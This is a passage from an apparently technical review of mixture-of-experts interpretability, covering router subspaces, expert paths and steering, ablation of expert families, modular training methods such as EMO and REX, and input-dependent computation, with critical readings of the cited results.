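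In a real model these directions do not line up with single numbers in the list, so Ye and colleagues find them by factorizing the router matrix R. This gives a matrix V whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span all the router's rows. For a hidden state h,

visible part = VVᵀh

blind part = h − VVᵀh

Multiplying by Vᵀ gives the component of h along each direction, and multiplying by V rebuilds a vector from those components. R times the blind part is exactly zero, so changing the blind part cannot alter the choice of experts at that layer. The visible part has at most as many dimensions as the layer has experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that is at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions.

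Ye and colleagues call the visible part "control" and the blind part "content". In six models, they trained probes on each part to predict the top-scoring expert at the same layer and at the next one.

| Part of the hidden state | Expert at this layer | Expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The 99% figure only confirms that the split works, since the visible part determines the scores. Ye and colleagues conclude from the other figures that each router acts on a short-lived signal, and that the experts use the blind part to prepare the signal for the next layer. On their account, the control signal "rotates" from layer to layer, so each layer sorts tokens by a different criterion, and together the criteria describe each token precisely.

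The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The paper describes 35% accuracy as almost no information, but guessing among 128 equally used experts would succeed less than 1% of the time. In the Qwen model, the blind part also has 15 times as many dimensions as the visible part, so its probe has many more inputs. That probe reaches 67% accuracy even for the current layer, where the blind part cannot affect the choice of expert, so a probe can score well from correlation alone.

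The rotation may be partly an effect of the method. Ye and colleagues found that the blind parts at neighbouring layers were similar in direction (0.75 to 0.90, where 1 means identical), while the visible parts were much less similar. But each layer's visible part depends on that layer's router. If two routers use unrelated sets of 128 directions out of 2,048, even an unchanged hidden state would give visible parts with a similarity of about 0.06 (128/2,048) and blind parts with a similarity of about 0.94.

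Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, allowed for this by rotating the visible parts of all layers into shared coordinates. A single linear formula, the same at every depth, then explained 39% to 71% of the variance in the next layer's visible part, depending on the model. Without the alignment, it explained little. Much of the control signal therefore seems to follow a regular pattern from layer to layer, and the routers differ partly in the coordinates they use.

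The roles of "control" and "content" are less separate mathematically than their names imply. The selected experts process both parts, and the experiment by Ahrac and colleagues on OLMoE suggests that they rely on information in the visible part.

### Paths that follow function and meaning

Ye and colleagues had language models write texts in which a colon marks a type in a computer program, introduces a list or explanation, or separates hours from minutes. They traced 500 of these colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Although the token was always the same, colons with different uses followed visibly different bundles of paths.

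The paths might still reflect the surrounding text more than the colon's function. A colon in a time always follows a digit, and a colon before a type nearly always appears in code. Comparing the colon's path in a clock time inside a program with its path in a clock time in a letter would help separate the two explanations.

In a broader test, Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens whose top-scoring experts matched in every layer from 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish "grasa" (fat) and a Chinese term for blood lipids, and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. They describe these as representative of thousands of groups.

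*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that experts in the middle layers serve several languages. It compared how four models routed the same passages in different languages. Routing for a passage and its English version generally differed most in the first and last layers and least in the middle, at least for languages the model could handle. In the middle layers, the closer a language's routing was to that of English, the better the model understood the language.

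Raising the scores of middle-layer experts that are unusually active on English mathematics or medical texts improved results on the same kind of task in other languages, typically by 1% to 2%. Doing the same in other layers made results worse. This supports the idea that languages share experts, although the evidence concerns individual experts and averages over whole passages, not exact paths.

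### How coherent any fine partition would look

Nine layers with 32 experts each allow 32⁹ ≈ 35 trillion possible paths. If 10 million tokens chose among them at random, we would expect only one or two pairs to match. The thousands of groups that share a path are far more than chance would produce. But a large body of text repeats the same word in nearly the same phrase many times, and Wang and colleagues showed that similar hidden states get similar router scores. Groups of near-duplicates would therefore look coherent even if the router had learned nothing about meaning.

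Ye and colleagues sorted the tokens at each layer into 32 clusters in three ways, using only the visible part of the hidden state, only the blind part, or all of it. They then grouped tokens that stayed together through layers 8 to 16 and had an automated judge rate 100 groups of each kind. The judge rated at least 95% of the groups as interpretable in all three cases.

Coherence therefore does not distinguish paths from other fine partitions, but the groups differed in how varied their tokens were. Ten tokens from a group included on average 4.3 different ones when the clusters used the visible part of the hidden state, 1.1 when they used the blind part and 1.4 when they used the whole state. Most groups of the last two kinds were one token repeated. The experiment shows that the visible clusters are more varied in wording and equally interpretable, not "substantially more monosemantic",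 as the paper's abstract calls them.

Automated ratings are a weak test in any case. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extracted features from language models with random weights. In many settings, automatically written descriptions fitted these features about as well as they fitted features from trained models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

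The features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few. The best evidence Ye and colleagues have is therefore the variety of tokens in the visible clusters, which a partition by word alone would not produce. To attribute this variety to the router, however, they would also need to cluster tokens on an equally small set of directions that the router does not use, because reducing 2,880 dimensions to any 32 might discard a lot of information about exact wording. They also counted only the top-scoring expert, while gpt-oss-20b runs four per token, so tokens on the same path could differ in three of their four experts at every layer.

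### Forcing tokens onto a path

Finding that tokens with something in common share a path does not establish that the path does anything for them. Athmaram, Rao and Ma tested this by intervening on the choice of experts. In *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026), they built a target path for each use of the colon, and for each of several concepts, from a few example tokens. The target at each layer is the expert that most often has the highest score for those examples. While the model was writing, they changed that expert's score:

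new score = old score + s

with s usually 8, in layers 16 to 31 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The target then joins the active set, and the router chooses the other seven experts as usual. For comparison, they gave the same bonus to a random path, with one expert drawn at random in each layer.

They first steered colons that introduce a type in program code onto the clock-time path in layers 8 to 39. The model then wrote strings of digits instead of types such as "int" or "float". The share of digits in the output rose from 0.087 without steering to 0.792, compared with 0.018 for the random path. The paper reports a 44-fold increase over the random path, but the increase over the unsteered model is about ninefold. Many of the strings, such as "188108824081", are not times, so the path seems to promote digits more than times of day.

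For religion, the researchers built the path from Chinese words and measured its effect on English ones, so that the model could not succeed by repeating the examples. On 60 neutral prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", the path raised the probability of English religion words to 7.1 times its level under the random path. For a second list of words, not used to build the path, the factor was 12.4. Thirty different random paths all had smaller effects.

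The probability was still below 1%, and the generated text hardly changed. The money path raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the random level, but these words made up about 1% of the words the model wrote, no more than with a random path.

Athmaram and colleagues suspect that digits become common in the output because each digit the model writes makes another more likely, even without steering. Steering only the first token raised the digit fraction from 0.085 to 0.21, and steering the first four raised it to 0.60. A religious word at the start of a neutral sentence may not have the same effect, but they did not test this part of the explanation. A simpler possible explanation is that a word with a probability below 1% will seldom appear, whether or not it would make similar words more likely.

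### Few concepts can be steered

Athmaram and colleagues tried nine concepts. Only religion and money responded strongly, at about 20 and 6.3 times the random path in this experiment. Law responded weakly, but not at all on its second word list. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably.

Promoting the nature path made nature words less likely and religion words more likely. Promoting the law path increased the likelihood of religion words about as much as that of legal words. Religion words may be easy to make more likely in this model. Neither the distinctiveness of a concept's vocabulary nor the rarity of its words predicted which concepts would respond.

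Forcing a token onto the path for food does not make food words more likely, which is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the claim that each of thousands of paths stands for one idea. This may be because the path was built by taking the most popular expert at each layer separately, so perhaps no single food word follows the whole sequence. But the money path did work, even though money words were routed to the same expert only 48% of the time.

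The steering experiment by Ternovtsii and Bilak had a larger effect, raising the total probability of time-related words from 0.17 to 0.49. The results are not directly comparable, because their model has far smaller experts and the prompts already favoured time words.

### How much of the effect comes from the weight

Adding 8 to an expert's score both selects the expert and increases its weight. A top-scoring expert in this model normally has a weight of about 0.42. The bonus raised this to about 0.96, leaving 4% of the weighting for the other seven experts combined. With a bonus of 6, the target was already the top expert in every steered layer, yet increasing the bonus to 8 raised the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457.

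To separate the effect of the expert from that of its weight, Athmaram and colleagues forced either a religion expert or a random one into the active set at a range of weights. At a nominal weight of 0.42 (0.55 as delivered), the religion experts made religion words 3.45 times as probable as in the unsteered model, although the uncertainty is wide (1.44 to 9.82) and the result for the second word list was not statistically significant. The religion experts had no effect at a nominal weight of 0.125, which is an equal share among eight experts. Random experts did not raise the probability above the unsteered level at any weight.

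A random expert might fail to steer the model only because it is rarely used or produces weak outputs. Additional control experts therefore matched the religion experts in either how often the router selects them or the size of their outputs. Full steering with the religion path gave 3.7 times the probability obtained with the frequency-matched control and 6.6 times that obtained with the output-matched control. The choice of experts clearly matters, but its effect is modest and less certain at the weights the model normally uses.

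Results on other models were weaker.

| Model | Active experts | Concepts with a path of their own (of six) | Religion words, relative to random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 | 7.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 3 | 3.2 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 | 0.2 |

Steering has hardly any effect on OLMoE, which has distinct paths for all six concepts, and more effect on Qwen1.5-MoE, which has distinct paths for three. These results, reported by Athmaram and colleagues, do not support their suggestion that steering works where concepts have distinct paths.

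OLMoE's resistance comes partly from not rescaling the selected experts' weights to add up to 1. The bonus therefore raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98, which made the layer's output larger than usual. When Athmaram and colleagues held the total at its normal value, the clock-time path raised the digit fraction from 0.043 to 0.281. But only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time, and the religion path still did not raise religion words above their unsteered level.

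All these experiments test whether a path is enough to produce an effect. Testing whether the model needs the path in ordinary use requires ablation. Athmaram and colleagues removed one target expert at one layer when the router had selected it naturally, and compared this with removing a similar expert that was not on the path. They found no reliable difference, possibly because other experts compensate for a single missing one. Nobody in this exchange has yet removed a whole path.

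### A path as a candidate component

A path is useful to an assessor only if it recurs, and exact paths through the full depth of a model rarely do. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) recorded the top-scoring expert in each of 24 layers, with 16 experts per layer, for 7.18 million tokens and counted 6.26 million different paths. At least 5.3 million tokens (74%) must therefore have followed a path that no other token in the sample did.

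Gu and colleagues emphasize that tokens concentrate on a small fraction of the possible paths, which is almost unavoidable with 7 million tokens and about 10²⁹ possible paths. Routes recur over shorter bands of layers, such as the nine layers that Ye and colleagues chose, or as bundles of similar paths, such as those of the colon token. In both cases the researcher decides where the component begins and ends, and how much variation to allow.

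A model can work with far fewer paths. Gu and colleagues trained a variant in which groups of neighbouring layers share a router, and identified its most common paths after 1.25% of training. They then restricted routing to those paths for the rest of training. With 500 paths, the average score on standard tests was 48.9%, about the same as without the restriction (48.7%). It was 48.2% with 100 paths and 46.2% with 10. This suggests that developers could build models whose paths are easier to list and inspect, with little loss in performance. It does not show that ordinary models rely on a few hundred paths, because the experts had nearly all of training to adapt to the restriction.

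Each router chooses experts using a hidden state that the previous layer's experts have just changed, so a token's path is determined one layer at a time. The process starts again with the next token, and no part of the model stores the path.

Engineers have measured how predictable these steps are, because a program that can identify the next experts early can load them into fast memory before they are needed. In *Who Should Own the Expert Cache?* (2026), a predictor working one layer ahead identified 64.7% of the experts the model then used, though the figure ranged from 1% to 84% depending on the layer. Errors build up when predicting across more layers, and according to *SeqMoE* (2026), methods that predict from earlier layers work only one to three layers ahead.

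So a path is a recurring route with partly predictable effects, which the model computes anew for each token. An assessor could monitor for a known path much as for a feature, and for some formats and a few concepts could expect forcing the path to change the output in a particular way. Nobody has shown that a token placed on the first few steps of a path would continue along the rest without further intervention. Athmaram and colleagues added their bonus at every layer in the band, so their results leave this question open. If the token did continue, the path would be a mechanism as well as a record of where the token went, because the early experts would be producing the hidden states that select the later ones.

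## Groups of experts as separable modules

When Athmaram and colleagues removed one expert from a path, nothing reliably changed, perhaps because other experts compensated. Compensating for the loss of a whole group is harder. If a group of experts is a module for some ability, removing it should damage that ability and spare the others. Researchers can also keep the group and discard most other experts to see whether the ability survives. A group could pass only one of these tests. For example, a group might be enough for arithmetic, but removing it might not damage that ability because experts outside the group can do arithmetic too.

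For a removal test, researchers should choose the group using one sample of text and fix that choice before removing anything. Otherwise they could try many groups and report the one that happened to look selective. They then remove the group, measure the target ability and several others on new text, and repeat the removal with random groups for comparison. The random groups should receive as much router weight as the chosen one. For example, 16 of a layer's 128 experts might receive 40% of the router weight on Arabic text. Without matching, 16 random experts would receive about 12.5%, so removing them would probably harm Arabic less even if the chosen experts did nothing special.

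### Six expert families in Command A+

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, ran a removal test on Command A+, Cohere's open-weight model. It has 218 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active, and each expert layer runs 8 of 128 routed experts and one shared expert. For each of six categories of text, they picked a family of 16 experts whose use rose most on that category. They registered each family and its expected role before removing any experts. They then masked one family at a time by setting its router scores to minus infinity, so that the router chose other experts.

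A family of experts counted as a module if it met two conditions. First, the rise in loss on its own category when it was removed had to be more than two standard deviations above the average rise from removing random groups of 16 experts. Second, the loss on any other category of the same kind (language or skill) could rise by at most a third as much. A stricter rule required both conditions to hold even at the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals.

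| Family removed | Rise in loss, own category | Limit from random groups | Largest rise elsewhere | Ratio | Simple rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 | pass | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 | fail | fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 | pass | fail |
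| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 | fail | fail |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – | fail | fail |

Only the Arabic family passed both rules. Without it, perplexity on Arabic text rose from 8.2 to 49. These runs used the model with expert weights rounded to four bits, but the Arabic result was almost the same at full precision (1.81). Spanish was borderline. It passed the simple rule by 0.002 in the rounded model and failed it by 0.015 at full precision, although it had looked clearly selective on a different set of passages.

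The results also depended on the measure. When Salomone and colleagues scored the model's answers instead of measuring its loss, removing the mathematics family lowered scores by 16 points on a mathematics test and 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam they used to measure general reasoning. But the two tests had only 25 and 80 questions, and MMLU-Pro itself includes mathematics, physics and engineering, so some of the apparent drop in general reasoning may be a drop in mathematics. Removing the code family had no effect on scores on 60 programming tasks, but it raised the loss on the text of programming problems by 1.29.

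The paper concludes that apparent modularity "mostly dissolves" under careful measurement, but for some families the evidence shows only that modularity is unproven. Removing the Spanish family raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43, which is within the range for removing 16 random experts (up to 0.64). The mathematics family's effect on general text is also no larger than random removal can cause. That family has a lower ratio than the Arabic one, and it failed the strict rule because its effects were small compared with the uncertainty.

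The way the families were built may also have hidden some structure. The paper lists the two experts shared by the Arabic and Spanish families as 30 and 86 without naming a layer, which suggests that each family was a single list of 16 numbers that was masked in every layer. Experts are numbered separately in each layer, so expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 30 in the next. Families chosen layer by layer might have been more selective.

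The random groups, however, matched the families in size but not in how much they were used, so any family could more easily show a larger ablation effect than a random group. Salomone and colleagues checked their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where earlier work had found separate experts for languages and tasks. The language groups there overlapped by 0.60 with one another and by 0.19 with the task groups. In Command A+, the language groups overlapped by 0.49 with one another and by 0.40 with the skill groups. The Qwen3 result confirms that the method can detect separate groups in routing, but not that its ablation step would identify a module.

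### Whether heavily used experts matter most

Choosing a group by how often the router uses its experts assumes that use indicates importance. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this assumption in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At each of 200 token positions, they ranked the active experts by a statistic, such as how often the router selects each expert across a large body of text. They switched off only the highest-ranked expert, then only the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic tracked importance, removing the highest-ranked expert would usually raise the loss more.

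They tried four statistics at five layers in each model. None of the 60 comparisons met their criterion, which required two significance tests to agree after a correction for the number of comparisons. The largest difference was 0.22 standard deviations. The paper describes the signs of the differences as inconsistent, as expected if there were no effect. But 44 of the 60 differences are positive, including 14 of the 15 for the size of an expert's activations, so a weak relationship seems more likely than none. It would be of little use for identifying the important experts on a given token.

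The router weight an expert receives on the token itself did only slightly better. Its one significant result was a difference of 0.23 standard deviations in OLMoE's last layer, and that result would fail the two-test rule that Engmann and colleagues applied to the other statistics.

Redundancy may explain much of this. In the early and middle OLMoE layers tested, switching off seven of a token's eight experts in one layer raised the loss by at most 0.083 on average. In the last layer the average rise was 0.431, most of it from a minority of tokens. The median rise there was below 0.02, but one token in twenty had a rise above 2.6. An average over all tokens can hide a strong dependence on an expert for a few tokens. Each test removed experts from only one layer, so the model might not tolerate losing as many in every layer at once.

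### A committee for every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang and colleagues reported "standing committees", groups of experts that rank near the top in at least eight of nine exam areas and best combine high rank with stable rank. A layer's committee has one to five experts and receives up to 70.5% of the router weight.

Masking a committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the share of exam questions answered correctly from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer, and raised the share with no answer from 3% to over a third. The paper acknowledges that it did not systematically compare this with masking random or equally used experts. In the worst case, the model was right on about 5% of the questions it did answer, while guessing among four options would give 25%, so removing the committee may have disrupted the way the model gives answers more than its knowledge.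 By default, the method uses the routing just before the answer, so it could well pick out experts involved in answering.

The committees also depend on the text. When the researchers repeated the search on web pages in ten languages, the new committees shared one member with the exam committees in eight of the 14 layers reported and none in the other six. Random committees of the same sizes would share about one member in total across the 14 layers. The overlap is therefore greater than expected by chance, but most members differ between the two datasets.

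Results from other models do not suggest that a small core of experts is always essential. When Salomone and colleagues masked up to 32 of the experts that Command A+ uses most widely across categories, its MMLU-Pro score fell gradually, by about 11 points. *RA-MoE* (2026) identified the experts relevant to particular tasks in a DeepSeek-V2 model. The experts for school mathematics had an overlap score of 0.458 across English, Chinese and Spanish, but only 0.054 with those for a general exam in English. A common core could still exist alongside these task-specific experts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) reports that in models with shared experts, these dominate the set active across many tasks, which is expected because they always run.

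### EMO

The tests so far looked for groups in models that nobody had trained to have them. A different team, Wang and colleagues, designed EMO so that such groups would form during training. Most documents stay on one subject, so EMO makes all the tokens in a document choose their experts from one shared pool. For a document of T tokens, let pₜ(i) be the probability that the softmax over all routed experts gives expert i on token t. In each layer, the pool D is

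D = the d experts with the highest (1/T) Σ pₜ(i), summing over the document's tokens

The layer sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σ pₜ(j), summing over the experts j in D

Each token then uses the k experts in the pool with the highest probabilities. If the pool size d equals k, every token in the document uses the same experts. If d equals the number of routed experts, the layer works like an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer.

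EMO's training picks the pool size d at random for each document, from k up to the full number of experts. In a smaller experiment, a model trained with a fixed pool of 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, when it kept 32 experts per layer, but only 33.6% with all its experts. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0% and 38.1%, respectively. EMO also needs load balancing over many documents at once, because balancing over a few would conflict with the shared pools.

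The main model has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and 128 experts per layer, one of them shared. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final stage. They also trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same data, so the training objective should account for any consistent difference between the two.

The group for a subject consisted of the experts in each layer with the highest average router probability on sample questions. The other experts were discarded. A single sample prompt with worked examples was enough to find a good group. Keeping 25% of the experts lowered EMO's average score across subjects by about 1 point and the standard model's by about 10. Keeping 12.5% lowered them by about 3 and 15 points. The choice of experts mattered, since randomly chosen groups soon fell to the level of guessing.

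EMO's full score on MMLU is 42.8%, and guessing gives 25%, so losing 3 points removes about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. Losing 15 points leaves the standard model little better than chance.

The researchers also took the standard model after 1 trillion tokens and applied the constraint only during the final 50 billion. The table shows MMLU scores without further training on the exam subjects.

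| Experts kept per layer | EMO | Standard model, constrained late |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

Less than 5% of the training was enough to make the groups much more self-sufficient, though less so than in EMO. In the bottom row, only eight experts remain. Each token normally uses eight, so the router has almost no selecting to do, yet the model keeps over half of its advantage over guessing.

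The constraint slightly reduces performance. With all its experts, EMO scored slightly below the standard model on four of five sets of tests, for example 57.9% against 59.7% on tasks that require written answers, and slightly above it on MMLU. The paper describes this as matching the standard model.

Routing in EMO also follows subject matter more closely than routing in the standard model does. When Wang and colleagues clustered tokens by their router probabilities, the standard model's clusters included prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's included health, US politics, and film and book reviews.

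A group of 32 EMO experts did worse than a 32-expert model trained from scratch on the exam's "other" category of miscellaneous subjects, although such groups matched or beat that model on specific subjects. The averages above exclude this category because it is not a specific task. The paper interprets the weaker result as evidence that abilities are localized in particular groups.

However, these experiments only test keeping groups, so they don't rule out that experts outside a group can also handle its subject. The paper proposes removing groups, such as those for gambling or hazardous biology, as a future use. An assessor would need to test the model with the group removed to be sure that a capability was gone.

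In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a group of 32 experts further on its own, then put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but did not do as well as the group alone. The group can evidently be treated as a fixed module, at least for maintenance, although the router still chooses among its experts for each token.

### Boundaries chosen in advance

Developers can also decide in advance what each expert should hold. Some researchers have trained experts for named cognitive functions. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) instead assigned one expert to each of seven datasets, including news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts. The owner of each dataset starts from the same public model and adds a copy of the model's feed-forward sublayers as a second expert. The owner then trains this copy and its router row on that dataset, keeping everything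 else frozen. The developers later combine the experts and stack their router rows into one router, with no joint training. Because the router was never trained to choose among the new experts, the developers add a negative bias to each one's score to keep it from receiving too many tokens.

The combined model achieved an average relative improvement of 41% over the public one across 31 tasks. It also beat a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation, which suggests that assigning domains by hand need not reduce performance much.

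Removing one of these experts removes everything the model learned from that expert's dataset, because no other weights were trained on it. The model may still keep some of the related ability, though. Without the code expert, for example, it can still use whatever the public model learned about programming from ordinary web pages.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, created separate experts for hazardous text in models that had already been trained. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer, copied from existing experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text only the original ones, while the routers learn from both. Additional penalties steer hazardous tokens toward the new experts. The developers then remove the new experts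 and apply a conventional unlearning method to the remaining model.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 80.8% on a test of hazardous biology with the new experts and 32.4% without them, where guessing would give 25%. Its MMLU score fell from 80.1% to 77.2%. Most of the MMLU decline was in subjects related to the target. Across the three models tested, biology and health made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline from the original model.

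The new experts did not hold all the hazardous knowledge. In another model, Intern-S2, removing the eight new experts before the unlearning step lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. Removing eight random experts lowered it to 78.9%, but this control does not account for how heavily the model uses each group. On hazardous biology text, the new experts received 65% to 76% of the router weight, whereas eight random experts out of 256 would receive about 3%.

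Jin and colleagues also report that the removal survives later fine-tuning. After 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, the Qwen model scored 42.8% on the biology test, while the score with the best competing method had risen back to 78.3%. However, they fine-tuned the REX model with the new experts attached and removed them afterwards, so the comparison does not show how much knowledge someone could restore by fine-tuning the released version.

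### Very many small experts

If an expert is small enough, it may have room for only one job, and researchers could then assemble a module from many such experts. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, gave each layer 262,144 experts. To save memory, they built each one from two interchangeable halves. Leaving out constant terms, expert (i, j) computes

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx)

where Uᵢ is one of 512 sets of input weights, Vⱼ one of 512 sets of output weights, and σ the function between them. There are 512 × 512 combinations. Each expert shares half of its weights with 1,022 others, so removing it blocks a combination without deleting a separate block of weights.

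Park and colleagues assigned an expert to an exam subject if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other subject. Removing a subject's experts lowered that subject's score by 0.4 points for a miscellaneous category to 5.5 points for chemistry. No other subject lost more than 2.4 points. A MONET model of this size scores only about 35% on the exam, about ten points above chance, so its scores had little room to fall.

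The results for programming are clearer. In a version of MONET trained on code, removing the experts for one of six programming languages lowered performance in that language by 9 to 31 points, and in the other languages by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average. In OLMoE, no expert met the rule for being assigned to an exam subject, and removing the most active experts instead lowered performance in many subjects at once. Removing random groups of MONET's experts, matched for how often they are used, would be a more direct control than using a different model.

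In Ternovtsii and Bilak's model, switching off a single small expert lowered the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

### What a training constraint adds

Standard training rewards accurate prediction and balanced use of experts, and neither requires an ability to stay within a group of experts that works alone. The clearest module in Command A+ is for a language with its own script, which a router can easily distinguish. EMO shows that the architecture allows self-sufficient groups, since EMO has them and a standard model with the same layers and data does not. But a constraint separates only the things it distinguishes, which are documents in EMO, datasets in FlexOlmo, and hazardous and general text in REX. A planner or a goal could be active in documents of every kind, so none of these constraints would push it into one group of experts.

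## Input-dependent computation beyond expert layers

A network's use of a planner or a goal can vary with the input even if the planner or goal isn't located in a group of experts. Some networks vary how many layers a token passes through. Even in a dense network, which neurons affect the output depends on the input.

### Varying the amount of computation

Some tokens are much easier to predict than others, so a model can save time by using less computation on the easy ones. With early exit, an easy token leaves the model at an intermediate layer, usually once the prediction there is confident enough. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mixture-of-Recursions* that early exit often requires a separate training phase, which can make the model worse. They also note that a token that leaves early provides nothing for later tokens to attend to in the deeper layers.

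Mixture-of-Depths, a design from 2024, instead uses a router that scores every token in the text. Only the k highest-scoring tokens pass through the layer, and the rest skip it and keep their hidden states. This fixes the total computation in advance, but as with expert choice, whether a token is in the top k depends on later tokens. Developers therefore need an extra router or penalty in training so that the model can route each token without using later ones.

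Bae and colleagues combined routing with repetition. Their model applies the same block of layers, with the same weights, up to a set number of times. In each round, a router computes a score g from the token's hidden state h, and

new h = g × block(h) + h, if g is above a threshold

new h = h, otherwise

Only tokens processed in one round can enter the next. With three rounds, the first processes all the tokens, the second processes two-thirds of them, and the third processes one-third. In an alternative version, the router fixes each token's number of rounds at the start, which avoids any dependence on later tokens. Bae and colleagues tested base models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They report that, for the same training computation, their design predicted text better than ordinary transformers while storing fewer weights. The block is a persistent component by design, but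 its function may differ between rounds because it receives a different hidden state each time.

*LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (Meituan, 2025) describes a much larger model, with 560 billion parameters, in which some experts compute nothing and return their input unchanged. The router picks a fixed number of experts per token from both the working and the idle ones, so a token that gets more idle experts needs less computation. The model uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters per token, with an average of 27 billion. Without adjustment, the router would seldom choose the idle experts. The developers therefore adjust a bias on each working expert, much as in the balancing method of Wang, Gao and colleagues, until tokens use about eight working experts on average. In a smaller test, a model that averaged eight working experts per token predicted text better than one that always used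 eight.

*Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) adds idle experts to a trained model. In 110 sampled responses, the adapted model used more computation on tokens where it was uncertain, and less on code and mathematical expressions than on ordinary prose. The amount depended on the individual token rather than the difficulty of the task, so an assessor could not use it to gauge how much reasoning or planning a problem requires.

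According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), designs with very large pools of experts usually still select the same number of experts for every token. The paper lists idle experts, score thresholds and a variable k as ways to let that number differ between tokens.

### A dense network with changing active units

The function between the two sets of weights in a feed-forward sublayer can make a dense network's computation depend on its input. The simplest such function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Consider a network with one input and two ReLU units:

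f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(−x)

| x | Unit 1 receives x − 1 | Unit 2 receives −x | Active unit | f(x) | Formula near this x | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | −3 | Unit 1 | 2 | x − 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 2 | Unit 2 | −4 | 2x | 2 |

In the last row, unit 2 outputs 2, which the network multiplies by −2. Near that point, f(x) = −2 × (−x) = 2x, so the slope is positive. The weights are the same in all three rows, but the network applies a different linear formula in each. The formula changes only at x = 0 and x = 1, where a unit switches on or off.

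The same holds for a ReLU sublayer with thousands of neurons. Leaving out constant terms, its output is

W_out D(x) W_in x

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. As long as the same neurons are active, the sublayer multiplies its input by one fixed matrix, W_out D W_in. With 3,072 neurons there are 2³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁹²⁵ on-off patterns, although not all of them can occur. That is far more than the number of possible expert sets in a layer of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

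In an ordinary ReLU network, each neuron's own input weights determine which inputs activate it, without a router. This normally saves no computation, because the computer multiplies by all the weights before setting negative results to zero. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) counts token-dependent coefficients as conditional computation only if they change what the network executes later. An ordinary ReLU network does not meet that standard, even though its set of active neurons changes with the input. Many current models use smoother activation functions that seldom output exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as active.

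The example also shows why it matters what a researcher counts as a part. A large network has too many linear maps to list, and a particular map may never recur. The neurons that combine to form these maps are far fewer, and the network has the same ones for every input.

### Groups of neurons in pretrained transformers

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for groups of neurons with a common function in T5, a dense model with ReLU units, and in a Switch Transformer with 16 experts per layer. They used 576 small tests, of which 529 involved telling apart two senses of a word, 39 involved telling true facts from altered ones, and eight came from standard language tasks such as judging sentiment. For each neuron, they took the highest activation anywhere in a text and measured how well it separated the two kinds of example in each test.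 They counted the best 1% of neurons in a layer as specialized for that test.

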